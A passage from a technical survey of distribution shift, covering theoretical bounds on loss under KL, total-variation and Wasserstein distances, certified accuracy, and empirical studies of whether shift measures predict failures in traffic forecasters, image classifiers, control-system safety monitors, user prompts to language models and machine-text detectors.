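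Wu and colleagues also account for overfitting. They divide the mutual information between the model and its training data by the number of training points, and add the result to the KL divergence. For a good learning algorithm, this extra term vanishes as the training set grows, but the KL divergence between P and Q remains, however much data is added from the old distribution.

### Bounds on inputs alone

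In both bounds, P and Q are joint distributions of inputs and targets, but most monitors measure only inputs. The joint KL divergence is the divergence between the input distributions plus the average divergence between the two versions of p(y|x). Under covariate shift, p(y|x) does not change, so the second term is zero and the input divergence equals the joint divergence. The total variation between the inputs also equals the joint total variation in this case, so in the running example the limits of 0.25 and 0.20 apply to any loss between 0 and 1, however abruptly it changes.

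Even under covariate shift, the Wasserstein bound requires a further assumption about how the correct answers vary with the input. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when the feature exceeds 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and the model always answers 0. The model's output has a slope of zero, yet its error rate rises from 40% to 60% after the shift, because the correct answers change abruptly with the input. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states a bound that uses only the slopes of the model and the loss. The example contradicts this bound, whose proof assumes that the targets at two different inputs follow the same distribution.

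Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, measure shifts in the targets as well as the inputs. They find the optimal transport plan for the inputs, then measure the distance between the targets of each matched pair. If a model h has slope at most L_h, its average absolute error |y − h(x)| can rise by at most the average distance between matched targets plus L_h times the average distance between matched inputs. Older theory compared the targets at the same input, which is undefined for inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions.

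However, the second term can be large even when no concept shift has occurred. Suppose that y = x in both training and operation, and that the model predicts y perfectly. In the running example, the matched inputs are 0.5 apart, and so are their targets. The bound therefore allows the error to rise by 1, although the actual error stays at zero.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without labels from operation, an engineer can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the new p(y|x). *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how hard this is in practice for classifiers that answer only some of the cases they receive. When outcomes changed but inputs did not, monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. After a 5% change, fresh labels restored precision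 to 0.913, but the classifier answered only about half as many cases.

### The error that concept shift forces

For concept shift there is also a bound in the other direction, a minimum error that no model can avoid. Federici and colleagues define a model's error as the average KL divergence from the true p(y|x) to the probabilities that the model predicts. This is the model's excess log loss over the best possible predictions, not its error rate. For any model,

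training error + operational error ≥ I(y;T|x) / (1 − α)

where α is the smaller of the two sources' shares in the mixture. A model that sees only x has to give the same prediction for both sources. The best compromise, weighted by their shares, is the mixture's p(y|x), and its weighted average error is exactly I(y;T|x). Neither source has a weight above 1 − α, so the unweighted sum of the errors is at least I(y;T|x)/(1 − α).

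In the medical example, where the proportion of sick patients falls from one half to one tenth, I(y;T|x) is 0.043 nats when training and operational data are weighted equally. The training and operational errors must then add up to at least 0.086 nats. A model that has learned the training probabilities perfectly has no training error, so its operational error must be at least 0.086 nats, and is in fact 0.146. Neither a larger network nor more training data would help. To reduce the operational error, the model would have to fit the training data less well, or receive the source of each example or some other informative feature as an extra input.

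### Certified accuracy

Random noise can make up for the steep slope of a neural network. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for every shift within a Wasserstein distance ε:

1. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each input before passing it to the model.
2. Consider two inputs with the same label at a distance d. The total variation between their noisy versions is ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function from statistics. The model's probability of being right can therefore differ between them by at most ψ(d).
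3. Average this over the best transport plan. The curve of ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).
4. Measure the noisy model's accuracy on data from P, take a lower confidence limit, and subtract ψ(ε).

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the accuracy can fall by at most 0.20. This equals the total variation in the running example because both compare the same two bell curves. Doubling the noise reduces the maximum fall to 0.10, but it also blurs the inputs more, which may lower the accuracy in step 4. The method works for any model, with no limit on its slope.

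The guarantee covers only shifts that change inputs but not their labels, as when a photograph of a dog becomes darker. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between data points with different labels to infinity, so even a change in how common each class is makes the distance between the training and operational distributions infinite. A monitor that receives only inputs cannot measure this distance.

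For some image changes, Kumar and colleagues measure distance by the size of the transformation instead of the difference in pixels. Doubling the intensity of one colour counts as a distance of 1, however many pixels it alters. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. A version that gave the model one randomly chosen colour channel guaranteed 87.1% accuracy for colour shifts of any size. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such predefined distances may not suit more complicated changes, such as weather.

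*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of failure in operation without needing a slope or added noise. If W1 is at most μ, then at most a share μ/R of the mass can move further than R, since otherwise the average distance would exceed μ. The probability of failure in operation is therefore at most μ/R plus the probability that a point from P has any failure within a distance R. The paper bounds this second probability from the training data alone. A larger R increases the second probability but reduces μ/R, so the user tries several values of R.

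In one test, the model was the smallest convex shape around 500 random points in a disc of radius 1, and a failure was a new point outside the shape. For μ = 0.001, the bound on the failure rate was 0.209. Two shifts designed to cause failures produced rates of 0.072 and 0.118, so the bound was less than twice the higher rate. The method is far less useful for a shift as large as the one in the running example. With μ = 0.5, reducing μ/R to 0.1 requires R = 5, so the model would have to be right everywhere within five standard deviations of almost every training point.

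Other recent work extends the bounds to different kinds of model:

- Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) limits the loss of this coverage by a covariate-shift term, multiplied by a slope, and a concept-shift term.
- For diffusion models, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, prove that the unavoidable cost of a shift grows with the square of its W2 radius. Halving the radius cuts this cost to a quarter, while more training data reduces only the rest of the error.

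### Tiny distances with near-total failure

If the model is unrestricted, a small Wasserstein distance guarantees nothing about its error. In the rounding case, a model could answer correctly when a value has more than two decimals and wrongly otherwise. It would be right on all training data and wrong on all operational data, even though W1 is only 0.0025.

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove this in general for classifiers trained on synthetic data and give an example. They used four image generators to make 32,200 synthetic counterparts of real photographs of big cats and bears, then trained a classifier on correct labels for the synthetic images and inverted labels for the real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and reached 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce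 such a classifier, but testing on synthetic images alone could not rule it out.

Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how quickly both the model's score and the true log-odds of the label can change with the input. Neither can then change sign within some ball around each synthetic input that the model classifies correctly. The model's excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all these balls. The limit on the true log-odds rules out abrupt changes in the correct answer, like the one that made the constant model fail.

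### What a large distance implies

All the limits on the rise in loss are upper limits, so a large distance allows a large rise but doesn't imply one. If a feature that the model ignores moves by 1,000 units, W1 is at least 1,000, but the predictions stay the same. A shift can also make the model's task easier. If the model in the running example is wrong whenever the feature is below 0.25, its error rate falls from 60% to 40%, at the same distances as when it rose from 40% to 60%.

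The argument is more useful in reverse. When the average of a loss bounded between 0 and 1 changes by some amount, the joint distribution must have moved at least that far in total variation. For example, if delayed labels show that the error rate has risen by 0.30, but the total variation distance between the training and operational inputs is 0.20, covariate shift alone could explain a rise of at most 0.20, so p(y|x) must have changed too.

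### When the distance is an estimate

The bounds use the true distance, but an engineer has only an estimate of it. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that the radius in a guarantee therefore has to be an upper confidence limit on the distance. In the running example with 100 points on each side, about 8% of windows give an estimated W1 below 0.30. Treating such an estimate as exact would make the bound at least 40% too small.

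For data with a limited range, a safe limit is easy to compute. The sample W1 is never too low on average, and changing one of n points changes it by at most the diameter D divided by n. A standard concentration inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

W1(P, Q) ≤ reading + D · √( (1/n + 1/m) · ln(1/δ) / 2 )

For ages between 0 and 120, with 1,000 points on each side and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.6 years.

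The formula holds in any number of dimensions, but in high dimensions the distance measured from samples tends to be too large. In the ten-dimensional cube with 1,000 points in each sample, the measured distance averages at least 0.43 when nothing has changed, and the margin adds 0.17. For a loss between 0 and 1 with a slope of 2, the bound on the error is then typically above 1, so it guarantees nothing even before any shift. Chen and Xia propose an estimator that corrects the overestimate and prove how close it comes to the true distance.

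A classifier-based estimate of the JS divergence is a lower bound, so putting it into √(2·JS) does not produce an upper limit on the change in loss. A classifier that has learned nothing gives an estimate of zero even if the distributions differ, which would seem to guarantee that the loss cannot change. No finite sample can provide an upper limit on the KL divergence without further assumptions, because Q might lack a tiny range of values that P contains, which would make the divergence infinite.

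An engineer could instead assume that no input is more than B times as common in operation as in training, and estimate everything else from labelled training data and unlabelled operational data. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves that no valid procedure can then certify every case in which the model is good enough, however large the samples. The paper's own certificate requires the engineer to list a finite set of possible shifts in advance.

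## Do large distances predict failures in practice?

A large distance allows a large rise in error but does not imply one, so only experiments can show how often the two occur together. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested this on road traffic with Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, two pretrained models that forecast a new series from its recent readings without further training. In each of three datasets, with a total of 1,248 sensors, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with sensors in another area. For each of the nine shifts, they measured the change in the models' mean absolute error (the average gap between forecast and actual reading) and computed W1 between the two sets of raw readings.

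| Dataset | Shift | W1 | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | to weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | to off-peak hours | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | to another area | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | to weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | to off-peak hours | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | to another area | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
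| LargeST-SD | to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | to off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | to another area | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The first two datasets record speed in miles per hour and the third counts vehicles per 15 minutes, so W1 values can be compared only within a dataset.

Error did not rise with W1. In every dataset, the largest distance was for off-peak hours, when both models became more accurate. In LargeST-SD, the smallest distance was for weekends, the only change of time that made both models worse. Bishi and colleagues divided each W1 by the largest in its dataset, averaged over the two models, and found a rank correlation of −0.47 between distance and change in error. The p-value was 0.20, so this is not evidence that larger shifts are safer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the difference in means were no better at predicting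 the change in error, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.41.

### Forecasters that remove the level

Bishi and colleagues explain the mismatch by how these models prepare their inputs. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of each input window, divides by the window's standard deviation, makes its forecast on this standard scale and then converts the forecast back. If m(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of window x, and g is whatever the network does in between, the forecast is

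f(x) = s(x) · g( (x − m(x)) / s(x) ) + m(x)

Suppose every reading changes from x to ax + b, with a above 0. The proof that the forecast changes in the same way takes three steps:

1. The new window has mean a·m(x) + b and standard deviation a·s(x).
2. Its standardised values are (ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x), the same as before, so g gives the same output.
3. Converting back gives f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

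When a = 1, every reading shifts by b, and so do the forecasts and the true values. The error is therefore the same for any b, while W1 is |b|. If the shift in the running example raised every reading by 0.5, it would not change such a forecaster's error.

A change of scale can also make a large distance coincide with a fall in error. If traffic halves everywhere, W1 is half the average reading, which is a large shift, but the absolute error also halves, even though the forecasts are no better relative to the traffic. This probably accounts for part of the negative correlation. When Bishi and colleagues used a relative measure of error, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.12. Chronos-2's relative error in LargeST-SD rose by 63% in off-peak hours, when there is little traffic, while its absolute error fell by a third.

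The released models match the proof almost exactly. Doubling every reading in a window of real data exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed its error by 0.78%, a change Bishi and colleagues attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM standardises its inputs in a similar way and deviated by less than one part in a million.

Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, however. If it were, distances between standardised windows should predict errors better than distances between raw readings. Bishi and colleagues measured W1 between standardised windows, and its correlation with error was −0.56.

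### A failure on Saturdays

The weekend failure in LargeST-SD was probably, for the models, a case of concept shift, which no distance between inputs can detect. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but by only 2% on Sundays, and TimesFM's rose by 34% on Saturdays and fell by 10% on Sundays. Both models received the previous 128 hours of readings. Before a Saturday forecast, those hours fall almost entirely on weekdays, while before a Sunday forecast they include Saturday. The models therefore probably failed on Saturdays because the inputs looked like those of any working week but the correct continuation was different.

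Experiments with a trained model, Graph WaveNet, support this reading. Its average error on weekends was 15.4 vehicles per 15 minutes when its training data included weekends, and 29.3 when it was trained on the same amount of data from weekdays alone. More weekday data could not replace examples of weekend traffic. An adapter that updated Chronos-2 on each new input window raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8. In the best fix without retraining, Bishi and colleagues used only the calendar to choose the forecast, keeping Chronos-2 for weekdays and switching to a historical average on weekends. The historical average had a weekend error of 21.6, lower than either pretrained model's.

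### How far the traffic result reaches

Off-peak traffic is easier for any method to forecast, which confuses the comparison. Bishi and colleagues therefore measured how much of each model's advantage over the historical average disappeared under each shift. The correlation between W1 and this loss was +0.02 (p = 0.98). The other failure, in a different area of METR-LA, no longer counted as a failure because the historical average had lost even more accuracy there. The weekends in LargeST-SD still had the largest loss of the nine shifts.

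A correlation near zero from nine shifts is weak evidence of no relationship. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around +0.02 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The shifts also come from one domain and two models, and one of the nine results depends on how the researchers grouped the sensors. With other groupings, the error for a different area of LargeST-SD rose instead of falling. The weekend failure is clear only for Chronos-2, since the 95% interval for TimesFM runs from −2% to 20% and so includes zero.

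The study is more convincing as a counterexample than as an estimate of a correlation. A team that investigated the largest W1 first would have started with the off-peak hours, where nothing was wrong in absolute terms, and reached the failing weekends last.

### Where distance and error rise together

Comparisons between whole datasets have given more encouraging results. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, scaled each of 30 datasets, on subjects such as electricity, weather and web traffic, to the range from 0 to 1. They fitted a Gaussian to 20,000 stretches of 48 readings from each dataset and computed W2 between the Gaussians. They then trained two forecasting models on each dataset and tested them on all the others. The correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60 for two training datasets that they present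 as representative, one on road traffic and one on electricity. It was negative for at least one other, on hourly Uber journeys.

In a larger follow-up, *DISC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found weaker correlations. They used 46 datasets and two pretrained forecasters, Time-MoE and Lag-Llama. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on the others, either directly or after further training on the new dataset. The table shows the correlation between distance and error on 14 test datasets, averaged across the datasets used for the initial fine-tuning.

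| Measure | Time-MoE, direct | Lag-Llama, direct | Time-MoE, adapted | Lag-Llama, adapted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between fitted Gaussians | 0.445 | 0.361 | 0.516 | 0.011 | 0.333 |
| Optimal transport between samples | −0.007 | 0.125 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| MMD | −0.057 | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0.435 | 0.244 |
| Learned combination of measures | 0.601 | 0.697 | 0.617 | 0.479 | 0.598 |

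With a correlation of 0.333, the distance accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in error. Optimal transport between the samples themselves did worse than the Gaussian version, perhaps because using just 100 stretches of 16 readings from each dataset leaves a high noise floor.

Almost every column had a different best single measure, and an engineer could not have known which to choose without first seeing the errors. Liu and colleagues therefore learned a weighted combination of ten measures from transfers among 32 other datasets. This raised the average correlation to 0.598, but the method requires a collection of past shifts with known errors. The way the weights are chosen also matters. A random search over 7.9 million combinations, using the same 32 datasets, reached only 0.291 on the test datasets, which is lower than the Gaussian distance alone.

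Some of these correlations may have little to do with shift. Liu and colleagues point out that the error on a new dataset also depends on how hard that dataset is to forecast. If erratic series tend to lie far from all the others, their distance and error will both be high, but the error would be high even for a model trained on similar data. The traffic study had the opposite problem, since its most distant data were the easiest to forecast.

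Experiments with generated images give the clearest positive result. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, used an image generator whose output depends on a vector of random numbers. They trained classifiers on images from one region of these vectors and tested them on images from regions that overlapped with it less and less. The test images still looked like ordinary photographs of the same classes, but accuracy fell mostly linearly as the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image grew. This average is at most the W1 distance between the two sets.

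The slope of the line varied between classifiers. Training on randomly altered copies of the images made it flatter, so the same distance reduced accuracy by less, although accuracy still fell by around 10%. Doubling the training set without widening its range made almost no difference. An engineer would therefore have to measure each model's slope on shifted data with known labels before using distance to predict a loss of accuracy. The experiment varied one factor at a time and kept the relationship between images and labels fixed, which removes most of the reasons for distance and error to diverge.

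### Almost equal distances, unequal accuracy

Earlier work in computer vision found the same problem with more varied shifts. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on copies with 14 types of corruption, such as blur and noise. Two corrupted sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the training data, but the classifier's accuracy on them was 61.06% and 46.99%. For MMD, distances of 87.63 and 88.35 corresponded to accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%. These pairs show that accuracy can differ by 14 to 19 percentage points at nearly the same distance, but because they were selected, they don't show that the distances carry no information.

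The alternative that Xie and colleagues propose makes no comparison with the training data. It groups the new images by predicted class, finds the centre of each group in the model's embeddings, and measures how far these centres lie from the centre of all the images:

score = ln( Σ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1) )

Here mⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the group's centre, μ is the overall centre and k is the number of classes. When a corruption makes the classes hard to tell apart, the centres move together and the score falls. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit on the scores explained 97% of the variation in accuracy. Two shifts of equal size can have different effects if one moves all the embeddings in the same direction and the other moves the classes into each other.

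### The model's own confidence

A classifier's confidence in an image is the probability it gives to its chosen class. If these probabilities were accurate, the average confidence on a set of images would equal the accuracy, so we could estimate accuracy without labels. But most networks are overconfident, so their average confidence is usually higher than their accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) reduce this error in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* by using the change in average confidence, which they call the difference of confidences.

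Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80% on familiar data, and its average confidence drops to 70% on new data. Using the new confidence as the estimate of accuracy gives 70%. The difference of confidences instead subtracts the 15-point drop from the familiar accuracy, which gives 65%. This estimate is correct if the classifier is overconfident by 5 points on both sets. If its overconfidence grew to 10 points on the new data, the true accuracy would be 60% and the estimate would be 5 points too high.

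Guillory and colleagues compared this predictor with distance measures on a range of image classifiers. For most methods, they fitted a line relating the measure to the loss of accuracy on artificially corrupted images, then used the line to predict accuracy on new collections such as sketches and video frames. The table shows the average error of these predictions.

| Predictor | Average error, percentage points |
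|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 |
| MMD | 10 |
| Average confidence, without a fitted line | 9.2 |
| Difference in average entropy | 7.5 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance also predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did. Classifiers trained to tell old images from new ones, which give a lower bound on the JS divergence, were hardly better than assuming no change. Both families of distance therefore failed on natural shifts. But on new types of artificial corruption, the Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences both had an error of 3.9 points. Distances can predict accuracy when future shifts resemble those used to fit the line, but people monitoring a model can seldom be sure that they will.

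Disagreement between models is another signal. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, so its confidence drops where they disagree. The difference of confidences from a single network predicted accuracy better than an ensemble's average confidence did, and using the difference of confidences with the ensemble also improved its predictions of accuracy.

Confidence also misses some failures. On photographs that researchers had picked because they fool classifiers, the difference of confidences was wrong by 39 points on average. Plain average confidence was wrong by 48 points, and most of the distances did worse. Like any distance between inputs, confidence cannot detect concept shift.

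In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort plankton images from a camera in a Swiss lake into 35 classes. They then labelled test images from ten other days, which fell within a two-year gap in the training data. The camera, its depth and its location had not changed, yet one network's accuracy fell from 92% in its original test to 77% on the new images. A change in the mix of species could not alone explain the fall. Accuracy was lower than the network's original results for each species would imply for the new mix, so the species themselves must have looked different.

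The researchers measured the shift with the Hellinger distance, which, like the PSI, compares the shares in each bin. The average of the distances computed separately for each species rose with the loss of performance, but computing it requires knowing which species each image shows. The version without labels, which a monitor would have to use, correlated poorly with the loss. Average confidence was lower on days further from the training data and tended to be lower on days when accuracy was lower. The researchers also report a weaker correlation for a "Wasserstein distance", but their formula adds up the differences between bins and ignores how far apart the bins are, so the result provides little evidence about W1.

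### Monitoring safety instead of shift

A monitor meant to prevent accidents could predict them directly. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue for this using a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed gravity and the length and mass of the pole. The system is safe as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Its safety margin is the smallest gap to either limit over 20 time steps. For many settings, the cart's movements became much less probable under the training conditions while the safety margin stayed high, so a shift detector would have raised an alarm even though the system was working.

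Lin and Lee (2025) add in *Monitor and Recover* that needless alarms also do harm, citing medical monitors whose excessive caution led to alarm fatigue and endangered patients. Models usually respond to a detected shift by abstaining, which is little help in a moving vehicle with nobody to take over.

The monitor that Lin, Dutta and colleagues built predicts the system's path, computes the safety margin along it, and puts an interval around the result. It raises an alarm when the interval includes unsafe values. To keep the intervals honest under any shift, it adjusts them after each step. If δ is the intended share of misses, the working level δₜ changes by the rule

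δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next interval. Adding up these changes over T steps shows that the average of eₜ differs from δ by exactly (δ₁ − δₜ₊₁)/(Tγ), with the last level taken at t = T. The level cannot run away, because below 0 the interval contains every value and cannot miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The difference therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, with no assumption about the data.

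The guarantee is slow to take effect. With a target miss rate of 5%, a starting level of 5% and γ = 0.01, it keeps the actual rate within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within about 1 point after 10,000. It also covers only the long-run average, so the misses could cluster at the most dangerous moments. In simulations of two racing cars, the monitor caught most collisions in time, and retraining its predictor as conditions changed kept false alarms down.

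This approach requires somebody to define what counts as safe, and the monitor must receive the true outcome soon after each prediction. Lin, Dutta and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the obstacles and the state of the system. If fog causes an error in a camera's estimate of the distance to an obstacle, the computed safety margin will be wrong too. Measuring the distance between current images and the training images could still reveal that something has changed.

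The strongest argument for distances is that they can be computed without knowing outcomes. Operators of a traffic forecaster can measure its true error within three hours and compare weekday and weekend errors directly, so they gain little from a proxy. A lender may wait years for defaults, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. By the time its error rate has visibly risen, it has already made the bad loans. A distance can also reveal a broken sensor or a change of units on the day it happens, before any outcome is known.

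If labels are expensive but obtainable, an engineer can use a distance to decide when to collect them. About 400 randomly chosen labels are enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points. Some labels should come from windows with low distances, because choosing windows by W1 alone would have given the failing Saturdays the lowest priority.

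## Can these measures follow the prompts sent to language models?

Almost every prompt sent to a language model has its own wording. If a monitor compared prompts as exact strings, a window and a reference sample would have almost none in common, so the plug-in JS divergence would be close to ln 2 even if nothing had changed. A Wasserstein distance needs a ground metric, and Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOL* that word sequences have no natural metric that reflects meaning. Counting changed words, for example, puts "the dose is safe" close to "the dose is unsafe" and far from "you can take this amount". A monitor therefore has to turn prompts into embeddings or sort them into categories first, and its readings depend on that choice.

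### MAUVE

MAUVE is a score for comparing machine-written text with human text. It applies KL divergences to clustered embeddings, in steps set out in *MAUVE* (2021):

1. Pass every text through a language model to get its embedding.
2. Pool the two samples and group the embeddings into k clusters.
3. Count the share of each sample in each cluster, which gives binned versions of P and Q.
4. For mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1, plot the points (exp(−c·KL(P‖R)), exp(−c·KL(Q‖R))), where c is a scaling constant, usually 5.
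5. Report the area under the curve.

A low score means a large shift. Identical distributions score 1. If the samples have no cluster in common, KL(P‖R) is −ln λ and KL(Q‖R) is −ln(1 − λ). The points are then (λ^c, (1 − λ)^c), and the area is 0.004 for c = 5. With scores computed from the exact densities, the running example would score about 0.95, and a shift of 1.1 standard deviations would score about 0.55.

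The number of clusters, k, is usually a tenth of the number of texts in each sample, n. By the earlier formula for the bias of a plug-in estimate, the JS divergence for unchanged data is then too high by about (n/10)/(4n) = 0.025 nats. A larger sample does not reduce this bias, because k grows in proportion to n. Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE for one model and dataset was still changing at 5,000 samples. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error of a related score by roughly √(k/n) + k/n + 1/k. This bound shrinks fastest if k grows as the cube root of n, which suggests about 10 clusters for 1,000 texts instead of 100.

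The embedding matters more than the choice of divergence. Pillutla and colleagues found that scores based on different information divergences ranked text generators identically, while some optimal-transport versions missed expected trends. They also found that most language-model embeddings worked, but embeddings built from matching strings did not. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) reports that clusters of text embeddings respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change.

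Even two embeddings from the same network can have different weaknesses. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words near the start of texts with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect this when it used the network's state at the last word. Averaging the states over all words fixes this, but the score then falls close to zero when meaningless tokens are inserted at a rate of only 10%, so it cannot distinguish moderate from severe damage.

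Their own measure, SOL, keeps the states at all positions, so each text becomes a cloud of points. It projects every cloud onto a random direction, sorts the projected values, and projects the sorted list again to get one number per text. It then computes a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two sets of numbers and averages the result over many directions. SOL detected the changed openings and agreed with human rankings of text generators better than MAUVE did. Those tests used generated text, so its value for monitoring prompts is unknown.

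### 192 shifts in real prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied MAUVE to real users' prompts in a framework called LENS. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They divided about 479,000 English prompts by time, by place, and by user group, based on how early people started and how often they wrote. They measured each of the resulting 192 shifts with 1,000 prompts on each side.

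To see whether the shifts made answers worse, they fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which made 81 models. Each model then answered 100 prompts from the new distribution, as did an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on other data from that distribution. GPT-4o judged which answer to each prompt was better. In the table, BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets of prompts have in common.

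| Shift | MAUVE | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Between places | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random split, no shift | 0.96 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The score of 0.96 for random splits is close to the 0.97 that sampling noise alone would produce with 100 clusters, so the shifts in the other rows are real. But the score for places may exaggerate the change. Seegmiller and Preum averaged the network's states over all words, the method that Kornhardt and colleagues found to saturate. One of the prompts illustrating the shift to Paris is also in French, although the researchers had filtered for English, so part of the shift may be a change of language.

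On average, the models lost 73% of comparisons. This percentage shows how often their answers were worse, but not how much worse, since a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

Seegmiller and Preum describe shift and loss as correlated but give no correlation coefficient. As the gap between training and use grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. Single splits are too noisy to show this trend, but it appears in averages over many splits. With 100 prompts, a loss rate of 44% has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from chance alone, which is about the same as the standard deviation of the loss rates for shifts over time.

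MAUVE predicted the loss rate poorly across the three kinds of shift. User groups differed the least by this measure, yet models tested on a different user group lost about twice as often as models facing a shift over time. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, but a model trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California prompts lost 77% of comparisons, compared with 44% for shifts over time.

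The experiment's design probably explains much of this difference. In the tests over time, the oracle's training data covered both the older months and the new one, so the two models had learned from similar prompts. In the tests across user groups and places, the training data came from separate populations.

A win rate of 1% or 2% is still surprisingly low for two versions of the same base model. Frequent users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. WildChat's answers also came from several OpenAI models, and some oracles may have learned from better models than others. Loss rates for random splits would have helped separate these effects from the shift itself.

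The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts and then gains different customers. They do not show that a general-purpose assistant gets worse when its users change. Such an assistant learns from far more varied data. The study also compared each model with a model specialized in the new prompts, not with its own earlier performance, so a model could do worse than the specialist while still answering as well as it did before.

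### Distances and detectors of machine-written text

In a second test on text, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), *Detecting the Machine*, compared distances directly with classifier failures. They trained five classifiers to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested whether the classifiers could recognise text from five other language models. They fitted Gaussians to 64-dimensional embeddings and measured how far each new generator was from ChatGPT. The table shows the results for one classifier, based on the language model BERT. The last column is the fall in AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human one.

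| Generator | KL, nats | W2 | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.02 | 0.81 | 0.023 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.11 | 0.82 | −0.003 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.006 |

The two generators closest to ChatGPT by W2 caused the largest falls. Over all five classifiers, the rank correlation between distance and the fall in AUROC was −0.30 for KL and −0.37 for W2 on one collection of questions, and −0.44 for KL and −0.32 for W2 on another. Only the KL correlation on the second collection was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and even that overstates the evidence, because the 25 pairs of classifier and generator contain only five different distances. The Fréchet distance is the square of W2 here, so it ranks the generators in the same order and necessarily gave the same correlations.

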